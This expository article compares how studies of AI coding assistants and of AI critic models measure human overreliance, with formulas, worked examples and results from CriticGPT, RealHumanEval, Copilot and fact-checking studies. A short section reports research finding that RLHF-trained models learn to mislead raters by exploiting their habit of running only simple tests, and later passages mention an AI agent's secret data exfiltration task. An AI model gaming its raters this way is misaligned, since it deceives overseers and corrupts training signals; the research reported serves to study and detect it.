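# How studies of AI coding assistants and of AI critics measure overreliance, and what can be compared

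## Two kinds of study that both speak of overreliance

An AI coding assistant is software that proposes or writes code for a programmer. It uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, including code, to continue whatever text it receives. The model's code often works but sometimes only looks as though it does, so the programmer has to keep deciding whether to accept it. Overreliance means following an AI where it is wrong.

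Researchers look for overreliance on code-writing AI in two kinds of study. In a coding-assistant study, people write programs with an AI that proposes or produces code, and the researchers record what the participants accept, whether they finish, and how good the result is. In a critique-assisted rating study, the participants are raters, people whom AI companies pay to judge model output. They judge code that one model has written, and a second model, the critic, helps them by commenting on what is wrong with it. Researchers in both fields worry about people trusting AI too much, but they mean slightly different events by overreliance because the sessions run differently.

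### A session with a coding assistant

Studies of programmers have mostly offered two forms of AI help, according to *The RealHumanEval* (2024), which introduced a web platform for such experiments. With autocomplete, the assistant suggests a continuation while the programmer types. With chat, the programmer asks for help in ordinary words and copies what is useful from the reply. *The RealHumanEval* tested both by randomly assigning 213 programmers to work with no AI, with autocomplete from one of three models, or with one of three chat models, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024).

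Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran sessions of up to two hours. Each participant took a short tutorial and then worked on a few small programming tasks in random order. One task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. Another was to write a function that opens a file but rejects any path outside a permitted directory. Participants wrote their code in an editor, could run it, and could look up anything on the web. Of the 47 people whose data the researchers kept, 33 had a second panel where they could query OpenAI's Codex model and paste its replies into their solutions. The other 14 worked without an AI. Participants answered a short survey after each task.

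The software logged every query, every reply and every time a participant copied a reply into the editor. The log shows what participants took from the assistant, but not whether they should have taken it. To judge that, researchers need a ground truth, an independent standard for which answers are right. Perry and colleagues used expert coding. They went through all the solutions, listed the mistakes, ranked them by severity and defined categories such as "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure". Two people then coded each solution. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.68 on every task (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Where they differed, three of the researchers discussed the case and the majority decided. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was so vague that many participants solved it in a way that never raised the security problem.

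Other coding-assistant studies count a program as correct if it passes a test suite. The measures from these sessions are the acceptance rate, task completion and the security of the finished code.

### Why anyone builds a critic

Critique-assisted rating grew out of the way companies train language models. After its first round of training on text, a model often does not behave as its developers want, and for many tasks no algorithm can check its answers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasoning for the next step in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. People could write good answers for the model to imitate, but that is expensive, and judging an answer is easier and faster than producing one. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements of model outputs and train a second model, the reward model,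 to predict them. Then they adjust the original model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A model trained with RLHF learns what raters approve of, which is not always what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Training optimises only this score. It therefore doesn't penalise faults that raters routinely miss, and it favours a faulty answer that looks better than a sound one.

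They tested this on programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, which served as ground truth. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. After RLHF, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were correct only slightly more often. The share of incorrect programs that the students judged correct rose by 18.3 percentage points.

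The training score in this experiment did not come from human ratings, because too few ratings of code existed to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because they had seen in a pilot that their students relied on a few simple tests. Their code experiment therefore showed that a model will exploit a known habit of raters once training rewards it for doing so. Their parallel experiment on reading comprehension used a reward model trained on real human preferences, and approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The mechanism therefore does not depend on the artificial score, although the evidence with real preferences comes from a task other than code.

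A critic is meant to narrow the gap between what raters approve and what is right. It takes a task and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. This assumes that checking a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. No rater could review it at reasonable cost, but a rater could read the few lines a critic picks out and decide whether they defeat the contract's purpose.

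### The first trained critics

The method in its present form goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022). They collected critiques that people had written of text summaries and trained language models to write similar ones. Then they asked labelers (their word for raters) to read a summary and write as many different critiques of it as they could think of. In half the sessions, labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was. Labelers could click a "use" button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

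Labelers with help handed in about 50% more critiques. That number alone is weak evidence, since a labeler who presses "use" without thinking also hands in more critiques. For some of the texts, Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and record the flaw. Assisted labelers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the critiques, and accepted as valid 71% of those from assisted sessions and 73% of those from unassisted ones.

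The help led people to real flaws they would otherwise have missed, and it did not make the average critique noticeably worse. But people wrote more critiques with help, and because about the same share were invalid, the number of invalid critiques rose too. The figures imply roughly 0.4 invalid critiques per misleading summary with help, against a little over 0.2 without. Some of the extra invalid critiques may well be model suggestions that a labeler adopted too easily, which would be overreliance on the critic.

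The summarization task was a more serious problem, because summaries have no objective standard of quality. Saunders and colleagues list this first among their limitations and add that labelers may have trusted the model's summaries too much. They wanted to move to harder tasks with clearer ground truth, such as coding.

### A session with a critic of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI. Their raters came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each rater received a programming question and a model's answer, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and wrote a critique, typically over about fifty minutes. In assisted sessions, the form already contained the critic's comments. The rater could keep,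 delete or reword them and add others before submitting the critique.

In another kind of session, the rater scores critiques. McAleese and colleagues showed a rater four critiques of the same code, without saying who or what had written them, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether the critique missed anything serious, whether it reported a fault that was not there, and how good it was overall. In a smaller experiment, the raters picked which of two programs was correct.

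The researchers mostly used planted bugs as ground truth. Contractors inserted subtle errors into model-written answers and described each error as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters can then check whether a critique found the planted bug, but the program may contain other bugs, so the planted one cannot by itself establish whether another complaint is justified. Planted bugs also differ from the errors models make unprompted, so the researchers used a second set of programs in which an earlier rater had already found a clear fault. They measured bug inclusion, the rate of hallucinated bugs, preferences between critiques and, in some cases, the accuracy of the final verdict.

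### One AI or two

In a study of coding assistants, a developer works with one AI, and whatever the developer accepts from it becomes part of the product. In a study of AI critics, a rater works with two AIs, the model that wrote the code and the critic that comments on it, and produces a judgement.

This changes what it means to rely on "the AI". If the critic correctly identifies a bug, a rater who dismisses the comment is wrongly siding with the model that wrote the code. If the critic misses the bug and the rater concludes that the code is correct, the rater is trusting both models. If the code is sound but the critic reports a hallucinated bug, following the critic is the mistake. A count of how often raters agree with the critic mixes these cases together. A developer's acceptance of a suggestion is simpler to interpret because only one model is involved, but one still needs to know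 whether the suggestion was good.

The two AIs are not independent of each other, either. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the same experiments started from the same underlying model, and in the work on summaries a single model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. Some evidence suggests that even models from different companies share blind spots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on judgement tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The two models' errors correlated at 0.60, while the errors of people and models correlated at 0.41. A critic may therefore be least useful when the code-writing model makes the kind of mistake that models tend to share.

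The comparison groups also differ. Unassisted developers have no AI, so the difference between them and assisted developers reflects the effect of introducing one. Unassisted raters are still reviewing model-written code, which they can trust too much, so the difference between them and assisted raters reflects the effect of adding a second AI.

| | Coding-assistant study | Critique-assisted rating study |
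|---|---|---|
| Role of the person | Developer, who writes a program | Rater, who judges a program that a model wrote |
| What the AI supplies | Code, as suggestions or chat replies | Code from one model, comments on its faults from another |
| What the person hands in | The program | A critique, a score or a choice between programs |
| Source of ground truth | Test suites, expert coding | Planted bugs, faults an earlier rater found, test suites |
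| Who bears the cost of an error | People who run or maintain the program | Later users of the model that learns from the judgement |

The last row describes what happens outside the laboratory, and for raters it rests partly on assumption. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data. Checking this would have meant training one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings to see which wrote better code, which was too expensive. They note that the assumption could fail if a critic introduced consistent biases of its own into the ratings.

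Evidence from outside coding supports the idea that raters lean on AI help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts. They found over-reliance when the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but more appropriate trust when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups of three raters answered 36.7% correctly without assistance and 20.6% correctly when shown a list of Sonnet's candidate answers. The researchers call this an observational comparison and do not claim that the assistance caused the drop. Neither study used a code critic, so they make the worry about critics plausible but do not measure it.

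Developers' work is changing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that much of the evidence on developers comes from code completion tools, while coding agents carry out many steps on their own and leave the developer to follow changes across files and answer requests for approval. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, participants reported a moderate shift towards verification. Some said they now spent more time checking, while others said they had become less careful. A developer who approves an agent's change does something close to a rater's job, but usually without a critic, and the code still goes into the product.

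## What counts as overreliance once it is measured

The idea of overreliance predates language models and comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), turned this into a standard for designers, which Jain and colleagues summarise as saying that reliance is appropriate when people's trust matches what the system can objectively do.

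Neither work supplies a number that a study of programmers or raters could report directly. Asking people how much they trust the AI is not enough, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. In one item from the experiments of Shi and colleagues, an AI trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, and raters judged whether its report to its manager was deceptive. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, because the agent disclosed the tips. Three raters without help answered correctly, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short argument. All three chose the wrong answer, with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%. The researchers chose this item because every answer was right without help and wrong with it, so it does not indicate how often this happens, but it does show that people can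 follow an AI while doubting it.

### Two formulas

Two measures of overreliance look at behaviour instead. The wrong-advice adoption rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that people adopt:

**wrong-advice adoption rate = wrong outputs adopted ÷ wrong outputs shown**

Added error compares people who have help with people who do not, on the cases where the AI is wrong:

**added error = error rate with help − error rate without help, on the same cases**

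Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks, and people adopt 72 of its 80 right outputs (90%) and 10 of its 20 wrong outputs (50%). The acceptance rate is then 82%, and the wrong-advice adoption rate is 50%. If everyone who rejects a wrong output goes on to solve the task correctly, people with AI help fail 10 of the 20 tasks on which the AI is wrong.

Whether the AI added errors depends on how those people would have done without it, which the 82% acceptance rate does not measure. If they would have failed 10 of the 20 tasks anyway, their error rate is 50% with or without help, and the added error is zero. If they would have failed only 2, the AI raised their error rate from 10% to 50%, an added error of 40 percentage points.

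The same acceptance rate can go with very different wrong-advice adoption rates. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks and people accept 82 of its outputs. They could have adopted all 80 right outputs and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, or 62 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones. Their wrong-advice adoption rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

The two measures are related. Let *a* be the wrong-advice adoption rate, *r* the error rate of people who reject a wrong output, and *u* the error rate of people without help. If everyone who adopts a wrong output fails the task, then:

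**added error = a + (1 − a) × r − u**

The example sets *r* to zero, which is generous, because someone can recognize bad code and still fail to write good code. The formula also assumes that adopting a wrong output always leads to failure. In programming this is often untrue, because a developer may accept a faulty suggestion and then repair it. Such cases raise the adoption rate without adding errors to the finished program.

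Added error also cannot exceed 1 − *u*, the share of cases that people would have got right by themselves. If 90% of people fail a task alone, even total deference to a wrong AI can add only 10 percentage points. Low added error on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence that people are using the AI critically.

Added error is more useful than the adoption rate for judging the consequences of overreliance. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, write that blind reliance does the most damage when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right alone. But the adoption rate can be a better guide to people's habits. People who adopt half of an AI's wrong outputs on tasks they would have failed anyway may do the same on tasks they could have solved.

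Added error is an average over a group, so it can hide harm to some people when others were helped. In the example with zero added error, the 10 tasks that people fail with help need not be the 10 they would have failed alone. Researchers could check for this by asking each person for an answer before showing the AI's, then counting the changes from right to wrong. But asking first alters the behaviour they want to measure. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people commit to a decision first reduced overreliance.

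### When the help includes a verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind defines over-reliance as added error. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

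The test set held 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a reference verdict from high-quality human raters. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a typical rater 75.1%. The researchers therefore looked for sentences where people could still help, and found them where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, about 11 percentage points below people working without help.

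They then split the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the AI's output. The interface warned raters in several places that what they saw could be misleading.

On sentences where the AI was right, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. On sentences where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, which the study defines as over-reliance. The two effects roughly offset each other, so their overall accuracy on the 280 sentences was not significantly better than that of raters without help. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that the raters were ignoring the AI.

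The group that saw only search results and quoted evidence did better. On sentences where the AI was right, the group's accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. On sentences where the AI was wrong, the group's accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Added error was therefore −2.5 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. This was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences.

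A wrong-advice adoption rate would make little sense for this group, because its members never saw a verdict they could adopt. Added error can still be used, since it only compares how the raters did with and without the help. Calling these cases "wrong" is somewhat loose, however, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, and they note that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may have been sound and useful.

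Added error has to be read alongside the gain on cases where the AI is right, because people who ignore the AI's help also show no added error. One group of raters saw two opposing write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They showed no overreliance, but they did no better than people without help even where the AI was right. The researchers suspect that these raters may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

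The study's measure of under-reliance is less satisfactory. It is how often raters are still wrong when the AI is right, without subtracting how often they would have been wrong alone. Any group that scores below 100% on those cases therefore shows some under-reliance, even if the AI helped it a lot.

In a later round the raters had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence alone no longer helped significantly, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate than raters without help. This matches the worked example with a lower *u*, where the same deference reduces accuracy more because people can do more alone. The published comparison does not establish that deference stayed the same between rounds, but the result can be explained without an increase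 in deference. A measurement on beginners may therefore understate the harm to experts who defer just as often.

### When adoption and harm come apart

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that participants often adopted wrong advice, but their accuracy did not drop. The study tested them on reading comprehension, factual questions, hard science problems and detecting deception. In one condition, participants saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a brief explanation. The comparison covers 122 items on which the model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them.

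On those 76 items, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61.0% of the time, but their accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 19.3% for people without help. Added error was therefore −5.3 points (95% interval −12.7 to 2.2). Under the fact-checking study's definition, this is not overreliance. Xu and colleagues call it overreliance because help raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and gave no significant gain where it was wrong. Rishub Jain worked on both studies, so the disagreement over the term does not come from separate research traditions.

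The unaided error rate explains much of the result. People without help failed about 81% of these items, so following the model could have lowered their success rate by at most 19.3 percentage points.

The 61% figure probably overstates how often participants adopted wrong answers. Participants who adopted a suggestion on these items were still right 22.0% of the time, so some of the suggestions they adopted must have been correct. This is probably because they saw two candidates, and the second was sometimes correct when the model's main answer was wrong. Multiplying 61.0% by the 78.0% of adoptions that were wrong gives about 48%, which is probably closer to the true rate of adopting wrong advice.

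Xu and colleagues told participants, including those in the comparison group, that they could use the internet or other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. If some people in the comparison group consulted a chatbot that made the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, the baseline error rate would be too high, and the study would underestimate added error.

Answers moved in both directions, which the average does not show. The researchers also looked at the majority answer on each low-confidence item. On 15 items, both of the model's candidate answers were wrong, and the majority was right without help but wrong with it. These items included judging the humour of cartoon captions and working through deeply nested logical expressions, which is tedious enough to make a ready answer tempting. On 18 other items, most participants were right even though both candidates were wrong. With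 only a few answers per item, some majorities will flip by chance, so the 15 cases cannot all count as harm from the AI.

Shi and colleagues used a similar form of help and found an effect in the opposite direction. Their raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong, individual raters' error rate was 12.6 points higher with help than without. In their other method, Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The rise with this method was 10.8 points.

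| Form of help | Gain in accuracy where the AI was right | Added error where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | −2.5 points, not significant |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | −5.3 points, not significant |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +10.7 points | +12.6 points |
| Smaller questions, partly answered (Shi and colleagues) | +17.5 points | +10.8 points |

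The results of the two studies that showed candidate answers may again differ partly because assistance could do more harm in one of them. When working without help in groups of three, the raters in Shi and colleagues' study were more often right where the model was wrong than the participants in Xu and colleagues' study, so assistance could turn more of their answers from right to wrong. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and the earlier study drew its items only from low-confidence cases.

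The positive figures have their own weaknesses. They come from an observational comparison that recruited raters separately for each condition. Shi and colleagues also sorted items by whether the model answered correctly in a separate run, but the advice raters saw did not always match that answer. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. Some raters will therefore have received bad advice on items that the analysis counts as "AI right".

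### Harm without a wrong answer to adopt

An AI can also mislead a person when its final answer is correct. One question in the experiments of Shi and colleagues asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini reached the correct answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the interface showed raters only the smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Three raters started from different filled-in facts, such as the birth year of a particular film-maker, and each arrived at a different wrong director. In one session, the correct name appeared in the first round as a low-confidence answer, which the interface left blank, and arguments in the second round led to its rejection.

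This example is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers picked it from a list of the items on which help had the largest effect on raters, and two of the three raters without help also got it wrong. But it does show a gap in both wrong-advice adoption and added error. Researchers calculate these measures only on items where the AI's final answer was wrong, and here it was right. Under the definitions in the fact-checking study, the item would count as under-reliance because the AI was right and the raters with help were wrong, even though those raters had, if anything, followed the AI's material too closely.

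A critic of code could likewise be right that a program is faulty but point to the wrong line, and a rater who spends the session on that line could miss the real bug. To catch this, researchers have to judge each comment the rater sees as well as the critic's overall conclusion.

### How the comparison itself can go wrong

Added error is the difference in error between two groups, so any other difference between them can affect the result. Shi and colleagues found and corrected two problems of this kind in their own data. For one set of questions, the group without help mistakenly included older responses, which gave it about seven answers per question, while the groups with help had about three. A majority vote among seven answers is more accurate than one among three, and this alone had reversed the apparent effect of the help. For another set, the software discarded 25.8% of the answers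 from people without help because of how they had typed them, but 0.08% of those from one of the groups with help.

The ground truth can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript on which raters seemed to over-rely on a model that called an agent's behaviour suspicious. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had sent data out, as the model described. The label apparently recorded whether the agent's secret task had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. The same problem could arise in a study of code if a critic reported a real bug that the researchers did not know about. Raters who agreed with the critic would appear to have accepted a hallucinated bug.

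### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

People can also rely too heavily on an AI when it gives them nothing to follow. In work on automated aids for pilots, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) separated errors of commission, where people act on the aid's wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out.

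Joachim Meyer, who studied warning systems, drew a parallel distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on as normal when it is quiet. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance in this narrow sense leads to errors of omission. In studies of AI, "overreliance" can cover both.

The distinction matters because different faults in the system affect the two responses. People have grounds to stop reacting to an alarm that often sounds for no reason, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. If the alarm often misses real problems, they have grounds to keep checking for themselves. A rater could therefore be suspicious of every comment from a critic and still assume that code without comments is fine.

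Both formulas also cover omissions if researchers count silence as an output. When a critic says nothing about a program, researchers can treat its silence as the advice "no bug here", which is wrong if the program has a bug. For buggy programs the critic says nothing about, added error is then the share that people pass with the critic minus the share they pass without it.

Many evaluations do not measure whether people who use a tool become less likely to notice problems it doesn't check for. For example, Worledge and colleagues' system helps courts review debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It checks seven legal requirements and flags any for which it finds too little evidence. In a controlled study, law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. These results are good evidence about the seven requirements,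 but they cannot be used to determine whether the students became less likely to notice other kinds of defects, which the system is not designed to flag.

### Three ways to fail with a critic

A rater who judges code with the help of a critic may pass bad code because it looks right. This is a failure of commission in which the rater follows the AI that wrote the code. It also happens without a critic, as it did with the students in Wen and colleagues' study. To measure it, researchers need programs they know are faulty and a count of how many the raters pass.

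A rater can also make an error of commission by following the critic and marking down sound code over a hallucinated bug. Researchers can detect this error only if the test includes sound programs. If every program contains a bug, a rater who rejects them all is always scored as correct, even when the reasons are wrong. Researchers also need a group without a critic, because some people reject sound code unprompted.

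The hardest failure to detect is a rater who stops searching because the critic reports no bugs. The result looks the same as when the code itself fools the rater, since a faulty program passes either way. Only comparing raters with and without the critic on the same programs can separate the two. Suppose a critic finds nothing in 20 faulty programs, and raters pass 12 of them without the critic and 15 with it. The 12 measure how convincing the code is, and the 3 extra, a 15-percentage-point rise in the error rate, measure the effect of the critic reporting no bugs.

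Comparing bugs that the critic flagged with bugs that it missed would be misleading. The missed ones are probably harder for people too, so raters would find fewer of them even if the critic had no influence. A critic may also miss only some of the bugs in a program. If it correctly reports one, the rater may stop there and miss a second. A study that records only whether the rater rejected the program would count this as a success.

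A coding-assistant study can show whether developers accept bad code because it looks right. If researchers log what developers accept and judge it against a ground truth, they can calculate a wrong-advice adoption rate. Added error is harder to calculate because the formula requires the same cases with and without help. Each developer words requests differently and gets different code back, so there is no fixed set of tasks on which the AI was wrong for everyone. A comparison with developers who work alone gives the net effect of good and bad suggestions rather than added error, and a benefit from the good suggestions can hide harm from the bad ones. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving everyone the same prepared suggestions, but the session would be less natural.

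An ordinary coding-assistant study cannot show people marking down good code over a hallucinated bug, because nobody in it receives a critique. It can come close to showing omission, where people miss a problem that the AI did not point out. For example, an assistant may write a function that opens a file but leave out the check that keeps users inside the permitted directory, and the developer may not notice. If developers without an assistant include the check more often, the assistant has probably drawn attention away from it. This still differs from relying on a critic that reports no bugs. A critic is meant to find faults, so when it reports none, a rater has some reason to think there are none. A developer has no such reason when a coding assistant mentions no problems, because an assistant that only writes code has not reviewed it.

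## Acceptance of code suggestions

The acceptance rate is the number of code suggestions a developer accepts divided by the number the assistant shows. It is cheap to collect, because the editor can log each suggestion and whether the developer pressed the key to insert it. Nobody has to judge whether the code was right, and for that reason the rate is a poor measure of overreliance. (Developers also accept or ignore comments from AI reviewers, but the rate here covers only code.)

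### How the denominator changes the rate

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, followed the suggestions that GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete assistant, made to 2,047 users over four weeks. For the average user, the software identified 13,085 moments when a suggestion might be appropriate. It showed 1,872 suggestions, and the user accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of the 504 were still unchanged. A larger number, 382, were at least mostly unchanged, which meant that the edits came to less than 33% on a standard measure of how far two texts differ. These counts yield at least five different rates:

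| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, per opportunity | 504 ÷ 13,085 | 4% |
| Accepted, per suggestion shown (the acceptance rate) | 504 ÷ 1,872 | 27% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion shown | 241 ÷ 1,872 | 13% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion accepted | 241 ÷ 504 | 48% |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion accepted | 382 ÷ 504 | 76% |

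The acceptance rate also depends slightly on how it is averaged. The 27% figure gives more weight to people who saw more suggestions. The mean of the users' individual rates is 26%, and the median is 24%.

Researchers can also count characters instead of suggestions, which gives long suggestions more weight. Suppose a developer accepts nine suggestions of 10 characters each and rejects one of 400 characters. The acceptance rate is 90% by suggestion but 18% by character. Ziegler and colleagues counted characters when developers accepted them. Researchers have to check the file again later to count the characters a developer keeps.

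Researchers count copying when they study chat assistants, which make no inline suggestions to accept. Perry and colleagues logged every copy from the assistant's replies, while *The RealHumanEval* gives the share of chat messages from which a participant copied code at least once. That share will be low for someone who asks many questions just to get an explanation, even if they paste in every piece of code they receive.

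Another variant is the share of the finished program that came from the AI, which includes code the developer wrote alone in the denominator. If a developer keeps 60 of the 100 lines an assistant writes, the AI's share is 75% of an 80-line program but 10% of a 600-line program, even though the developer kept the same proportion of the assistant's code in both.

### Acceptance as a sign of felt productivity

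Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub, which makes Copilot, wanted to know which measure from the usage logs best matched how productive developers felt. They were not studying overreliance. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot in a free preview, and could match 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

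Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with this score than any other usage measure did, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.24, and accounted for about 6% of the variation between respondents. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the score. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that a rough draft to edit may help a developer more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes.

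The result made acceptance a reasonable signal for a company comparing small changes to one product. As Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not show that accepting more suggestions makes anyone faster. People who like a tool may both accept more of its suggestions and rate themselves as more productive. Developers who accept code without checking it may also feel productive until the code fails.

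The researchers also warned against treating the acceptance rate as a target. An assistant could split each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other. A developer who wanted the whole suggestion would accept twice, while one who didn't would probably reject only the first half. This would raise the rate without making the assistant more useful.

### Acceptance and measured performance

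*The RealHumanEval* compared acceptance with how well people performed. The experiment first tested CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, each used for both autocomplete and chat. A later version added GPT-4o as a fourth chat model and covers 243 participants, most of them computer science students. The researchers assigned participants at random, except in the GPT-4o group.

Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could without outside resources. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The assistant's input included the task description only if the participant typed it in, because in ordinary work a model has no direct access to the programmer's intentions.

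Participants accepted 11.3% of the 5,204 autocomplete suggestions they saw and copied code from 35.8% of the 1,055 chat messages. Copilot's users accepted 27% of suggestions, but this difference doesn't show that they relied on AI more, because the study's software offered a suggestion whenever someone stopped typing for two seconds, while Copilot used other rules to decide when to offer one. Participants were also between 3 and 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for, so the acceptance rate depends heavily on how often the software offers suggestions unasked.

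| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

The times in the table combine autocomplete and chat. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Participants accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, yet they were much faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b and almost as fast as with GPT-3.5. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete complained that it lacked context, and some participants found its chat replies slow, which may partly explain the low uptake.

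The evidence for this mismatch is limited, because it comes from three models and some of the differences could be chance. The gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not significant (p = 0.19), nor were the gaps in copying. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was significant. In the clearest comparison, people completed tasks 22.8% faster with the larger CodeLlama chat model than with the smaller one (95% interval 2.8 to 38.7), although they copied from it no more often. None of the models significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

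The researchers call acceptance a "myopic" measure, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's formatting and then delete it. They also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, a pattern that fits the task times better than acceptance does. In the Copilot survey, however, acceptance was the better predictor of how productive people felt. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiment measured how fast people worked.

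### Why acceptance cannot show overreliance

An accepted suggestion may be right or wrong, so the same acceptance rate can go with very different wrong-advice adoption rates, as in the earlier worked examples.

If a developer accepts a function that lacks a necessary check and adds the check a minute later, the acceptance rate stays the same. A measure of unchanged suggestions would register the edit, but it would also register an edit that only renamed a variable. If the developer never notices the problem, the faulty function stays in the file and counts as a suggestion worth keeping. Measuring how long suggestions survive therefore filters out the mistakes developers catch but not the ones they miss, which matter most for overreliance.

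A log of accepted and rejected suggestions doesn't contain what the developer would have written alone, which researchers need to calculate how much error the assistant added. The log can also omit the assistant's influence. In *The RealHumanEval*, participants rejected a suggestion by continuing to type, so someone who read a suggestion and then typed the same idea would have counted as rejecting it.

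To calculate a wrong-advice adoption rate from such a log, researchers would have to judge the correctness of rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones. In the first worked example, 12% of the accepted outputs were wrong, but people adopted half of the wrong outputs they saw.

### Habits and settings that drive acceptance

Acceptance also varies for reasons that may have little to do with the suggested code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,239 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features, then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it was shown.

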